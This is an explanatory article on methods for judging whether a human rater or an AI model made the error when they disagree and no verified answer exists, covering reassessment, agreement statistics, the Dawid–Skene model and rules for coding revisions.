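# Using later reassessments to find out which rater was wrong when there are no verified answers

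## What is the problem when a person and a model disagree and nobody has the answer?

When a person and a computer model classify the same cases, they usually disagree on some of them. A verified answer would show who was wrong, but often nobody has one. One alternative is to judge the cases again and treat a changed judgement as a sign that the earlier one was mistaken. Researchers use versions of this method in text annotation, medicine, genetics, testing and reviews of scientific evidence.

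Suppose a political scientist wants to know which of 100 documents deal with commercial issues. A student reads all 100 and marks each one yes or no. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, does the same, following the same written instructions. The student and the model disagree on 10 of the documents.

The usual next step is to score the model using the student's labels as the answer key. The student automatically gets 100 percent, and the model gets 90 because each of the ten differences counts as its mistake. Using the model's labels as the key would instead give the model 100 percent and the student 90. If every document has one right answer, then exactly one of the two is right on each of the ten documents where they differ. If the student is right on *h* of them, the student has *h* − (10 − *h*) = 2*h* − 10 more right answers than the model, which could be anything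 from ten more to ten fewer. The labels alone don't determine *h*, and both could be wrong on the 90 documents where they agree.

The numbers in the example are realistic. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated coding tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts per study. The three researchers, all PhD students, and 13 language models coded the texts using the same instructions. On the task about commercial issues, two of the humans agreed on 90 of the 100 texts on average. They therefore disagreed with one another about as often as the student and the model do in the example, and using another student's labels as the answer key could have changed the model's score. Nakamura and colleagues point out that scoring against human labels cannot show whether the model is wrong, the human is wrong, or the text allows both readings.

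Medical regulators faced the same problem with diagnostic tests. The US FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) says a manufacturer should report a new test's sensitivity and specificity (the shares of people with and without the condition whom the test classifies correctly) only after comparing it with a reference standard, the best available method for establishing who has the condition. If the comparison is with anything less, the manufacturer does the same arithmetic but should call the results "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement". These figures depend on which rater is the basis for comparison. Suppose the student said yes to 12 documents and the model to 14, with 8 in common. The model matched 8 of the student's 12 yeses, or 67 percent, while the student matched 8 of the model's 14, or 57 percent. The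 FDA also warns that two tests can agree and both be wrong, and that a disagreement does not show that the new test is wrong.

### The terms

A *rater* is a person, panel or model that assigns a judgement. A *model* is a statistical or AI system that rates the same items as the human raters, and an *item* is one case to be judged, such as a text, a scan or a gene variant. *Ground truth* is an answer that someone has established independently of the raters being compared. Machine learning researchers often use the phrase more loosely, for whatever labels a dataset contains. The student's labels would count as ground truth in that looser sense, but not in the stricter one.

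The *first rating* is the judgement whose correctness is in question. A *reassessment* is a later judgement of the same item, by the same rater or another, and whoever makes it is the *reassessor*. A reassessment that differs from the first rating is a *revision*, and one that repeats it is a case of *persistence*. Neither term implies that the reassessment is right or wrong, since a revision can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

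*Accuracy* is how close a measured value is to a true value. JCGM, the international body that maintains the vocabulary of measurement, gives this definition in its *measurement accuracy* entry and warns against using "precision" to mean accuracy. *Reliability* is how closely repeated ratings agree with each other, whether or not they are right.

A thermometer that always reads two degrees high is perfectly reliable but never accurate. In water at 20 degrees it reads 22, and if the water is still at 20 an hour later, it reads 22 again. A hundred more readings would not reveal the fault, nor would a second thermometer with the same fault. Testing it in melting ice would, because the ice is at zero degrees whatever the thermometer reads.

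A *shared error* is a mistake that two raters, or one rater on two occasions, make for the same reason. For example, a coder who treats every mention of a company as a commercial issue will label the same document the same way in March and in June, and a model with the same habit will agree both times. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a paper on measures of agreement, cites earlier reviews to show that models are often more consistent with themselves than human raters are, but may reproduce systematic biases. A model's high self-consistency is therefore a poor reason to prefer its label on the ten disputed documents.

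### Three ways of lacking an answer

Sometimes a true answer exists but nobody has verified it. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* recounts a livestock competition that Francis Galton described in 1907, where hundreds of people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the scales gave 1,198. The ox had a weight before anyone measured it, so each guess was already off by a definite amount. A rating's error is likewise the gap between the rating and the truth, even if nobody can state it yet. The JCGM's entry for *measurement error* treats the error as known when a reference value is available, and unknown when people only suppose that a single true value exists. A partial check may still be possible. The FDA suggests applying an expensive reference standard to a subset of patients, or asking an expert panel to construct a standard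 independently of the new test's results.

Sometimes the answer will arrive later. A radiologist who calls a shadow on a scan harmless may learn within a year or two whether it was, and the FDA counts such clinical follow-up as a possible part of a reference standard. An "error" is then a rating that doesn't match what follow-up reveals. This is easily confused with a second sense of "error", which is poor reasoning from the information available at the time. An insurer can reason well from everything known when pricing a policy and still set the wrong price, losing money on claims that had not yet happened. Anyone who compares first ratings with later outcomes has to decide which kind of error to count.

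For other items, only considered judgement could make an answer right. Whether an online comment is toxic is a plausible example, since no instrument measures toxicity and no later event will reveal it. The contrast goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, where both speakers accept that the gods love all pious acts and no others, but disagree over whether the gods love the acts because they are pious or the acts are pious because the gods love them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* article explains how the philosopher Crispin Wright applies the contrast to judgement in general. A surface is square whatever anyone thinks, and a good judge can at best detect that, but on Wright's account the best judgements about an object's colour settle what colour it is.

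A rater can be wrong even when the right answer depends on judgement. Wright's best judgements require the object to be in full view and in good light, and the observer to be attentive, have normal sight and understand the concept. Someone who calls a red coat brown in a dark hallway is wrong, even if redness depends on judgement. A rater can likewise misjudge the toxic comment by skimming it, missing a quotation mark or misunderstanding the instructions. "Error" here means a judgement that differs from the one the rater, or a competent group of raters, would reach with proper care.

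People disagree about how far the word "error" applies when there is no verified answer. In *Noise*, their book about unwanted variation in human judgement, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein concede that the concept of error "depends on the existence of a true value" and is far harder to apply to evaluative judgements. The reviewer in Prospect's *Signal failure* (2021) thought this concession damaging, because criminal sentencing, one of the book's main examples, seems to be an evaluative judgement. The objection is stronger against a claim that a particular sentence missed the correct number of years than against a claim that the judge overlooked half the file.

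*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives two working definitions of error. Where all raters aim at one shared truth, an error is a departure from that truth, and in practice the researchers use the consensus label in its place. Where each rater may have a stable reading of their own, an error is a label that the same rater later rejects. The paper's example is the remark "You're being ridiculous." One rater calls it offensive on two separate occasions, another calls it inoffensive on both, and each stands by the label on review. One of them must be wrong under the first definition, but neither is wrong under the second.

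### When several answers are defensible

The two raters' different answers about that remark are an example of *human label variation*, in which one item has several defensible answers. Plank (2022) proposed the term in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. She preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because disagreement implies that the views cannot all hold, and she kept "error" for differences caused by things like slips of attention. In her view, a single truth makes sense for a question like whether an image contains a bird, but often does not for whether a comment is toxic. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) lists the usual explanations for variation: ambiguity in the item, plausible differences in interpretation, and factors specific to the individual rater.

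A majority vote does not remove the problem. Kucharski gives an example from GoEmotions, a collection of 58,000 Reddit comments that people tagged with 28 categories of emotion. Five people tagged the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" and no two of them chose the same set of tags. The dataset's rule kept any emotion that at least two people had chosen, which left only "approval", a tag that three of the five had not used. A model trained on such consensus labels predicted them better than 87 percent of the human annotators did. The model had learned what the aggregation rule tends to produce, which does not show that it understood emotions better than those people.

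*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an estimate that more than 30 percent of the examples in two datasets of human preferences contain disagreement, and that fewer than a quarter of those cases are purely annotation error. Nakamura and colleagues offer indirect evidence from their coding tasks. On the seven tasks where the humans agreed most, the models' average agreement with one coder was about 0.89 when the other two coders agreed, and about 0.66 when they split. Nakamura and colleagues take this as a sign that the texts or instructions were ambiguous, but it would also fit texts that have one right answer which is hard to find. They got stronger evidence by rewriting the instructions for one task with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the humans rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which suggests that,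 at least on that task, much of the disagreement had come from an underspecified question.

People commonly choose an AI system to grade other systems' output by checking how well its grades match a single human label per item. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) reports that when items or criteria are ambiguous, this can select a grader that performs as much as 34 percent worse than the one an alternative method would select.

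### A second look as evidence

Each label on the ten disputed documents may be a slip, a consistent misreading or a defensible view, and the two labels alone don't show which. Statistical models can extract some information from the first ratings alone, if one accepts their assumptions. Another option is to gather new evidence by asking someone to look again.

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used later reassessments to look for errors in the labels of 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators decided whether the second sentence of each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label they chose. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the labels and explanations, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

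In one example, four annotators labeled a pair of sentences and later reassessed the labels. The first sentence put the price of a newspaper preprint at perhaps "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the second put it at as much as $5. One annotator had answered that the second sentence followed from the first, but all four rejected this label on reassessment, including the annotator who gave it. Two had answered "neither", since a low price doesn't determine the highest price, and both stood by that answer. The fourth had answered "contradiction" and later rejected that label, although two of the other three annotators found it sensible.

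Chew and colleagues later analysed the same data under both of their definitions of error. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error when the standard was consensus, but about a third lower odds when it was each annotator's own second look. The first figure is partly circular, because the researchers used the annotation patterns to identify ambiguous items. Even so, the opposite results show that a second look measures something different from distance to the consensus.

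Across the dataset, annotators upheld 1,712 of their own 1,933 explanations on the second look and did not uphold the other 221. Using these answers to identify errors requires a coding rule. The rule must settle whether the 221 changes of mind show that the first judgement was wrong, or only that the annotator could have gone either way. It must also settle whether the 1,712 repeats show that the first judgement was right, or only that the annotator was consistent.

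## How much can the first ratings show by themselves?

Asking people to judge items again takes time and money. Since the 1970s, statisticians have developed ways to estimate raters' accuracy from the first ratings alone. These methods rely on assumptions about how the raters' mistakes are related, which often can't be confirmed from those ratings.

### Two raters are not enough

In the earlier example, the student and the model agreed on 90 of 100 documents. Here are two sets of facts that would produce exactly those ratings.

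| | Both right | Only the student right | Only the model right | Both wrong | Accuracy of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two good raters | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 95% |
| Two poor raters | 50 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 55% |

The ten disputed documents show only that the student's and the model's accuracies differ by at most ten points. If an outside study put the student's accuracy at 85 percent, the model's would be between 75 and 95 percent.

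If we assume that the two raters make their mistakes independently, we can rule out the second row of the table, since two independent raters who were each 55 percent accurate would agree only about half the time. But this assumption would not show which rater is better. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, count five unknowns: how common the true yeses are, how often each rater says yes wrongly, and how often each says no wrongly. Two raters' yes-or-no answers fall into four groups, and because the total is fixed, they supply only three independent numbers.

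### What a third rater adds

A third rater can make the problem solvable. Suppose that each rater is equally accurate on true yeses and true noes, and that all three make their mistakes independently. Two raters then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies. The algebra is simpler on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfection. Let x = 2 × accuracy − 1 for each rater, and c = 2 × agreement − 1 for each pair. The equation becomes c₁₂ = x₁·x₂.

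If someone already knows one rater's accuracy, this equation gives the other's. Suppose the student is known to be 90 percent accurate, so x₁ = 0.8, and the model matches 82 percent of the student's labels, so c₁₂ = 0.64. Then x₂ = 0.8, so the model is also 90 percent accurate, and scoring it against the student's labels understates its accuracy by 8 percentage points. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a more general version of this correction for AI systems that grade other systems' answers, allowing the grader's error rate to differ between right and wrong answers.

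The correction still depends on raters making their mistakes independently. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, describe human labels that are 90 percent accurate and a classifier that matches 90 percent of them. If the classifier's mistakes are independent of the human ones, it must be perfect. But it would match just as many labels if it repeated every human mistake and added an equal number of its own, and it would then be only 80 percent accurate.

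When nobody's accuracy is known, the third rater supplies two more equations, c₁₃ = x₁·x₃ and c₂₃ = x₂·x₃. Multiplying c₁₂ by c₁₃ and dividing by c₂₃ leaves x₁², so:

x₁ = √(c₁₂·c₁₃ / c₂₃)

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of the items, raters 1 and 3 on 66 percent, and raters 2 and 3 on 62 percent. The values of c are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For rater 1, x₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, which is an accuracy of 90 percent. The same calculation gives 80 percent for rater 2 and 70 percent for rater 3. Accuracies of 10, 20 and 30 percent would produce the same agreement rates, so the user also has to assume that the raters do better than chance.

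*Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran, 2014) derived an equivalent formula, added confidence intervals, and tested the method on three sets of answers from online workers and students. The formula's assumptions were false in all three: people tended to make mistakes on the same hard tasks, and wrong yeses and wrong noes were not equally common. The intervals still contained people's measured error rates about as often as they should have, or more often, except at low confidence levels in one dataset. This is encouraging, but two of the datasets had only 48 and 60 tasks per person, and small samples produce wide intervals, which can contain the measured rate even when the estimate is biased. One of these two datasets also used the majority's answer as the correct one, so the test couldn't detect mistakes that most workers shared.

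### When two of the raters share mistakes

In this example, the three accuracies are still 90, 80 and 70 percent, but raters 1 and 2 share some errors. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be wrong on 2 items in 100. If they are both wrong on 5 instead, their agreement rises from 74 to 80 percent, while rater 3's agreement with each of them stays the same. The formula then gives accuracies of about 95 percent for rater 1, 84 for rater 2 and 68 for rater 3. The shared mistakes raise the first two estimates and lower the third, even though rater 3's answers are the same.

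Stronger overlap can reverse the ranking. For example, two people who learned from the same handbook might each be 80 percent accurate, while a model is 85 percent accurate and makes unrelated mistakes. Out of 100 documents, each person gets 20 wrong, including 16 that they both get wrong. The people agree with each other on 92 documents, and the model agrees with each of them on about 71. The formula gives accuracies of 96 percent for each person and 73 percent for the model. If the two similar raters were models and the third were a person, the person would look like the weak rater. A majority vote wouldn't help, because the two similar raters outvote the third on every mistake they share.

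Walter and Irwig warned about this in medicine, where clinicians with similar training are likely to misclassify the same patients. There is now good evidence that AI models share errors too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven developers classify how pairs of sentences were related, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. On the main dataset, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

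9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The models in each of the three most correlated pairs came from different companies, so choosing models from different companies is not enough to make their mistakes independent. Some of these "errors" may have been defensible minority readings, but ambiguity can't explain all of the overlap, because the nine models were still worth only about 2.7 independent votes on the items where at least 80 percent of the people agreed.

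*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern across two kinds of AI judge that score work against written criteria. The judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels, even when the researchers used the vendors' more capable versions. The paper lists several possible causes, including shared training, overly literal reading of the criteria, and unwritten conventions that the human raters followed, but its data can't distinguish between them. So when two such judges outvote a person, that person may have made a mistake or may have followed a convention that wasn't in the written criteria.

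### The Dawid–Skene method

The three-rater formula treats wrong yeses and wrong noes as equally likely, which is often unrealistic. A cautious doctor may rarely miss a disease but often raise false alarms. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced a method that drops this assumption and also works with more than two categories. The method estimates how common each category is, how likely each rater is to give each label to items of each true category, and the probable true category of every item (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023, *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*).

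Walter and Irwig fitted this kind of model to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three readers recorded whether each man had thickening of the lining around the lungs (pleural thickening). The calculation for these data follows.

1. Start with the majority's answers. At least two readers said yes for 76 of the men.
2. Score each reader against those provisional answers. Reader 1 missed 11 of the 76, reader 2 missed 19 and reader 3 missed 12.
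3. Use these error rates to calculate each man's probability of having the condition. For each possible answer, multiply how common it is by the probability that each reader would give the rating they gave if that answer were true. Then divide by the sum of the two results.
4. Score the readers again, counting a man with a 30 percent probability as 0.3 of a yes and 0.7 of a no. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

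The final estimates were that 5.4 percent of the men had the condition and that readers 1, 2 and 3 missed 24, 36 and 25 percent of the true cases, respectively. False alarm rates were about 1 percent for readers 1 and 3, and 3.5 percent for reader 2.

These estimates affect how much each reader's vote counts. If only reader 1 marks a man as having the condition, the probability that he has it and receives these ratings is 0.054 × 0.765 × 0.356 × 0.251 ≈ 0.0037. The probability that he doesn't have it and receives the same ratings is 0.946 × 0.011 × 0.965 × 0.990 ≈ 0.0099. Given the ratings, the probability that he has the condition is therefore 0.0037 / 0.0136, or about 27 percent. If only reader 2 had said yes, it would have been about 6 percent.

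The method therefore produces a verdict on every disputed item, but the verdict can be unfair to reader 2. Reader 2 was the only one to say yes for 59 men, compared with 23 for reader 1 and 21 for reader 3. Walter and Irwig point out that reader 2 may have been less accurate or may have used different criteria, and that the results are also consistent with readers 1 and 3 sharing errors. We can't tell which from the ratings, because three raters provide seven independent numbers and the method has seven unknowns to estimate, so no data are left to test its assumptions. A fourth rater would give 15 numbers for nine unknowns. That would allow a check on whether the raters' errors are independent, although the check may miss real violations, and a failure could have other causes.

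Shared errors also limit the method's value with AI models. When Kohli used it to combine the nine models' answers on the main dataset, it was 70.7 percent accurate, while a simple majority vote was 72.0 percent accurate. On another dataset it did slightly better than the majority vote, with 89.5 percent accuracy compared with 88.7 percent. The tutorial *Working Dawid-Skene example with simulation*, posted on the user forum for the statistical software Stan, warns that the method's probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1 because raters tend to make the same mistakes on hard items.

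Small datasets can also lead to extreme estimates of rater error. In Dawid and Skene's own example, five anaesthetists used a standard form to rate the fitness for surgery of only 45 patients. Pullin and colleagues note that the original fitting procedure often produces error probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely believable. Their software avoids this by starting from a weak assumption that raters are right about 60 percent of the time. One of the anaesthetists rated the forms three times, several weeks apart. The standard method treats such repeats as independent evidence, even though a rater can repeat a mistake. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) proposes a version that accounts for correlation between repeated answers from a single language model.

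### Two raters and two populations

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, found a way to manage with only two raters, provided they rate items from two populations. The method has three conditions:

- The condition is more common in one population than in the other.
- Each rater has the same error rates in both populations.
- The two raters make their mistakes independently once the true answer is given.

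Each population gives three independent numbers, so there are six in total to estimate six unknowns: two error rates for each rater, and the prevalence (how common the condition is) in each population. As with three raters, a mirror-image solution fits equally well, so the user has to assume that at least one rater does better than chance.

Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer tine test. They used data on 555 people from a study in a southern US school district, where the estimated prevalence was 2.7 percent, and 1,322 people from a study at a Missouri sanatorium, where it was 71.7 percent. The method estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4 percent of true cases and the tine test 3.1 percent. Separate results from 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis were close, at 3.0 and 3.3 percent. The researchers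 had no similar check on the false alarm rates. Independence is also less certain for two skin tests than for an X-ray and a blood test, Hui and Walter's own example of tests with unrelated bases.

The student and the model could try the same approach by coding speeches from a trade ministry and a culture ministry. But the trade speeches may discuss commerce openly while the culture speeches mention it only in passing. A missed yes would then be more likely in the culture speeches, which would break the second condition. That condition is also doubtful when AI judges grade other AI systems' work. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates can depend on the particular record of actions it reads, so researchers can't generally assume that rates measured on one system hold for another.

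Another option is to give up on a single estimate. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption because language models share training data, benchmarks and training methods. Without that assumption, the ratings determine only a range of possible values, which can be very wide. If the student and the model agree on 90 percent of the documents and each does better than chance, their average accuracy could be from just over 50 percent to 95 percent.

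### How many people is a model worth?

Resnick and colleagues instead ask how many human raters it would take to match the model's performance, a question that needs no verified answers. They call this number the model's *rater equivalence*. To find it, researchers score the model against one human rater at a time and average the results. They then form panels from the other human raters, combine each panel's labels, and score the panels in the same way. If the model does better than one person but slightly worse than two, its rater equivalence might be 1.96, which corresponds to a panel with two people on 96 percent of the items and one person on the rest. A poor method of combining labels weakens the panels and makes the model look better.

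Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measured how closely the mix of answers from a panel of 32 models matched the mix that a large group of people had given to each item. On three language tasks, the panel did about as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly drawn human labels per item. Adding more models of the same kind would barely have helped, since the panel had already reached at least 94 percent of the estimated maximum. But a panel's human equivalent depends on the measure. When Li and colleagues measured how varied the models' departures from the human answers were, the same panel was equivalent to between 4.2 and 6.5 people.

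Rater equivalence is a sensible measure when human judgement is the standard, as it may be for whether a joke is funny. It is less suitable when there is a single right answer that nobody has verified. Resnick and colleagues prove that, in this case, no fixed number of human raters is guaranteed to give a classifier the score it would get against the truth. Scoring against a panel of three can even put two classifiers in the wrong order when scoring against one person ranks them correctly. In the handbook example, the model was more accurate than either person, but its rater equivalence would be less than one, because it matched each person on 71 documents and they matched each other on 92.

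### Harsh raters and unreliable scales

Scores and grades raise another difficulty, because raters may use the same scale differently. Researchers in psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational measurement, have long dealt with this in exams that several people mark. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied one of their tools, the many-facet Rasch model, to human ratings of text summaries. In its usual form, the log-odds of giving one score instead of the score just below it are:

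quality of the item − severity of the rater − difficulty of reaching that score

Fitting this model to many ratings gives quality estimates that account for some raters being harsher than others. But it only estimates how harsh raters are relative to each other. If one rater consistently scores the same summaries a point lower than another, we can't tell from the ratings whether the first is too harsh or the second too lenient.

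Hardy (2025), in *All that Glitters*, applied several psychometric methods to ratings of mathematics teaching in US schools, where even trained experts disagree a great deal. Models trained on lesson transcripts appeared to do better than people. For the quality of teachers' explanations, a model's ratings correlated at 0.46 with those of a randomly chosen expert, while two experts' ratings correlated at only 0.27. Hardy then estimated how much of the variation in ratings reflected lasting differences between teachers, rather than differences between lessons, raters or moments within a lesson. The share was 15 percent for the experts and about zero for the models, so the models had matched individual experts' ratings without detecting which teachers consistently explained things better.

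Chew and colleagues also use psychometrics to divide a labelling error into item difficulty, the rater's lasting tendencies, and temporary influences such as tiredness or distraction. When each rater has judged an item only once, a lasting misunderstanding and a momentary slip can produce the same label. One of the paper's examples is the true claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is. An annotator labels it true at first and false later, and the second label alone would look like ignorance of astronomy.

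## How is a reassessment turned into a verdict of error?

Besides a coding rule, researchers have to choose which items to judge again, who judges them and what that person sees. Each of these choices can change the result.

### The procedure

1. Collect first ratings from the human and the model, without showing either one the other's answers.
2. Choose the items to judge again. These are usually the disputed items, on which the human and the model gave different first ratings.
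3. Choose the reassessor, who could be the original rater, a new person, a panel or another model.
4. Decide what the reassessor sees besides the item, such as earlier labels or explanations.
5. Record the new judgement, allowing for a third answer or no answer.
6. Apply a coding rule, chosen in advance, that specifies which first ratings count as errors.

In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on what a text reveals about its speaker, annotators saw a model's answers only after giving their own, because seeing them earlier might have influenced their judgement. An expert then relabelled the disputed texts using refined guidelines. Some of the expert's changes favoured the model. For example, the model's answer had treated the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign of a vegetarian speaker, which the human annotators had missed.

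In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used most of the procedure to compare two AI judges. JEV is a cheap service that returns a verdict without any reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra costs far more. They started with 990 labelled items from three public test sets. They took all 163 items on which at least one judge contradicted the label, and added 20 on which both judges matched it. A member of the team judged all 183 without seeing the labels or the AI judges' answers. When the task was to pick the better of two responses, this person could choose either one, call both or neither acceptable, or say that the question had no clear answer.

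The two AI judges disagreed on 69 items from JudgeBench, a test set of hard questions in areas such as mathematics and coding. The reassessment favoured GPT-6 on 57 of them and JEV on one, and was inconclusive on 11. On another test set, about whether the evidence provided supports an answer, both AI judges contradicted the label on 26 items. The reassessment supported the judges on 24 of these, so most of these apparent model errors were probably mistakes in the labels.

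The researchers' plan, fixed before the work began, called for a second person to judge every item. A language model did so instead, and one of the researchers settled the 39 items on which it differed from the first person. The person and the language model agreed on 84 percent of the JudgeBench items, but on only 58 percent of those from RewardBench, which has more ordinary questions about which response is better. The RewardBench verdicts (17 for GPT-6, five for JEV and seven indecisive) are less secure, since another reassessor might well have reached different ones.

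### What the reassessor can answer

On a disputed item, the reassessor can side with the human or the model, choose a third answer, or be unable to decide. Studies that offer only the first two options force the other cases into them. In *Peerify* (2026), a person settled disagreements between two language models about whether the evidence supported claims from peer review. The person saw both labels in random order, without the models' names, and could replace them with a new one. The person chose one model's label about 49 percent of the time and the other's about 41 percent, and thought both were wrong in the remaining tenth or so. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) rechecked human annotators' disagreements with two models, 35 for one and 31 for the other. Most were the model's mistake, but in a few cases neither side had given the right answer.

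Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti (2021), in *Interrater Disagreement Resolution*, recommend an "ambiguous" option so that raters don't have to make arbitrary choices. Raters who use it should say what is ambiguous, since the problem may be in the instructions and not in the item. The researchers also advise against letting a "dictator" settle every dispute, because this can hide that the task was badly specified. Instead, they ask raters to discuss each disagreement and identify its cause.

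In one test of this approach, annotators checked whether articles on the history of philosophy explained how their authors had chosen their sources. They found that 62 percent of the disagreements came from someone treating equivalent cases differently, 7 percent from simple mistakes, 21 percent from unclear instructions, and 10 percent from differences in expertise. If researchers recorded only the final labels, they would count a simple mistake and a reasonable reading of an unclear instruction as the same kind of error.

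The procedure also needs a rule for when reassessors disagree. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people rechecked possible hallucinations, which are unsupported claims in a model's output. They saw the original label and the answers of two language models, judged the cases separately, and then discussed any differences. If they still disagreed, the verdict was decided by majority vote. The five votes were their own two labels, the original label and the two models' answers. On a yes-or-no question, the two people's votes would cancel out and the three earlier ratings would decide. Two models that had made the same mistake could then outvote a correct original label.

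### The symmetric rule and the one-sided rule

Suppose a human and a model disagree on 100 yes-or-no items and the human judges them again. The human switches to the model's answer on 30 items and repeats the first rating on the other 70.

A *symmetric rule* counts a revision as a human error and a repeat as a model error. A *one-sided rule* also counts a revision as a human error, but leaves the item undecided after a repeat.

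| | Human errors | Model errors | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric rule | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| One-sided rule | 30 | 0 | 70 |

The choice of rule can determine which rater looks better. Suppose the 100 items came from a set of 1,000, and both raters were right on the 900 where they agreed. Under the symmetric rule, the human is 97 percent accurate and the model is 93 percent accurate. Under the one-sided rule, the human could have made anywhere from 30 to 100 errors, so the human's accuracy is between 90 and 97 percent and the model's is between 93 and 100 percent. The human could therefore be anywhere from four points more accurate than the model to ten points less accurate.

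The one-sided rule is more cautious because people can make the same mistake twice, but its results are easy to misread. A report of "30 human errors and no model errors" would make the model look excellent, even though the rule could not have found a model error in these data. Researchers who use the rule should always report the undecided items. They could also ask the model to judge the items again and count its revisions as model errors, although a model can repeat its mistakes too.

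Both rules assume that every revision is a correction. If the human was right at first and then switched to a wrong answer, both would wrongly count the first answer as an error. The symmetric rule also assumes that each item has only one right answer. If a comment could reasonably count as either toxic or harmless, a human who stands by "toxic" has not shown that the model's "harmless" is wrong.

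When there are more than two possible labels, the rules must also cover a reassessment that matches neither rater's label. The natural choice is to count both raters as wrong, since the reassessor has rejected both labels. If the reassessor can't decide on an item, it stays undecided under either rule.

Researchers should choose the rule for counting a rating as an error before they see the results, because the number of errors can depend heavily on it. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for mistakes in ten widely used datasets, including ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An algorithm used a model's predictions to flag 5,440 of 50,000 ImageNet images as possibly mislabelled. Five online workers then judged whether each flagged image matched the original label, the model's label,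 both or neither.

The researchers counted an original label as an error unless at least three of the five workers chose it. This gave 2,916 errors, or about 6 percent of the images. But a majority preferred the model's label on only 1,428 of them. On 597, a majority said that both labels fitted, on 293 a majority said that neither did, and on 598 there was no majority. Requiring a majority for the model's label would have given about half as many errors from the same answers.

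### When annotators judge their own labels

Reassessment can be used on disagreements among people as well as on disputes between a human and a model. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used it in the VariErr dataset, described earlier, to separate annotators' mistakes from defensible differences. Their four annotators were trained in linguistics and could give a pair of sentences more than one label. Each spent about 26 hours on the first round, writing labels and explanations, and about 15 hours on the second, when all four judged each of the 1,933 explanations. They could answer yes, no or "I don't know", and gave 7,732 judgements in total.

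An annotator upheld an explanation only by answering yes, so "I don't know" counted as not upholding it. A label was an error if none of the annotators who gave it upheld their own explanation. For example, all four annotators gave the label "contradiction" to a pair of sentences about Jesuits in Asia. One later answered "I don't know" about their own explanation, but the label was not an error because the other three upheld theirs.

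*On Human Label Variation and Explanations in Natural Language Inference* (Peng, 2025), a talk by one of the dataset's creators, contrasts this rule with the usual approach, in which annotators discuss their differences until they agree on one label. Any label changed to reach agreement then counts as a corrected error. The VariErr rule lets an item keep several labels, as long as someone who chose each one still supports it.

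The researchers also measured the effect of letting the other annotators decide. Under this peer rule, an explanation was kept if at least two of the three annotators who had not written it answered yes.

| | Rejected by its own author | Rejected by peers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations (1,933) | 221 (11.4%) | 332 (17.2%) |
| Labels, counted once per item (878) | 129 (14.7%) | 236 (26.9%) |
| Items affected (500) | 188 (37.6%) | 258 (51.6%) |

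The error rate therefore depends on what one counts as well as on who decides. Weber-Genzel and colleagues describe the 188 items as ones that annotators themselves identified as errors. But only 129 labels were rejected, so the 188 must include items where an explanation was rejected but its label was not. Only the 14.7 percent figure for labels matches the researchers' own definition of an error.

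Peers were stricter than authors overall, but authors also rejected some explanations that peers did not. For the label "neither", meaning that the second sentence neither followed from the first nor contradicted it, authors rejected 61 of their own explanations and peers rejected 118. Both groups rejected only 26 of the same explanations.

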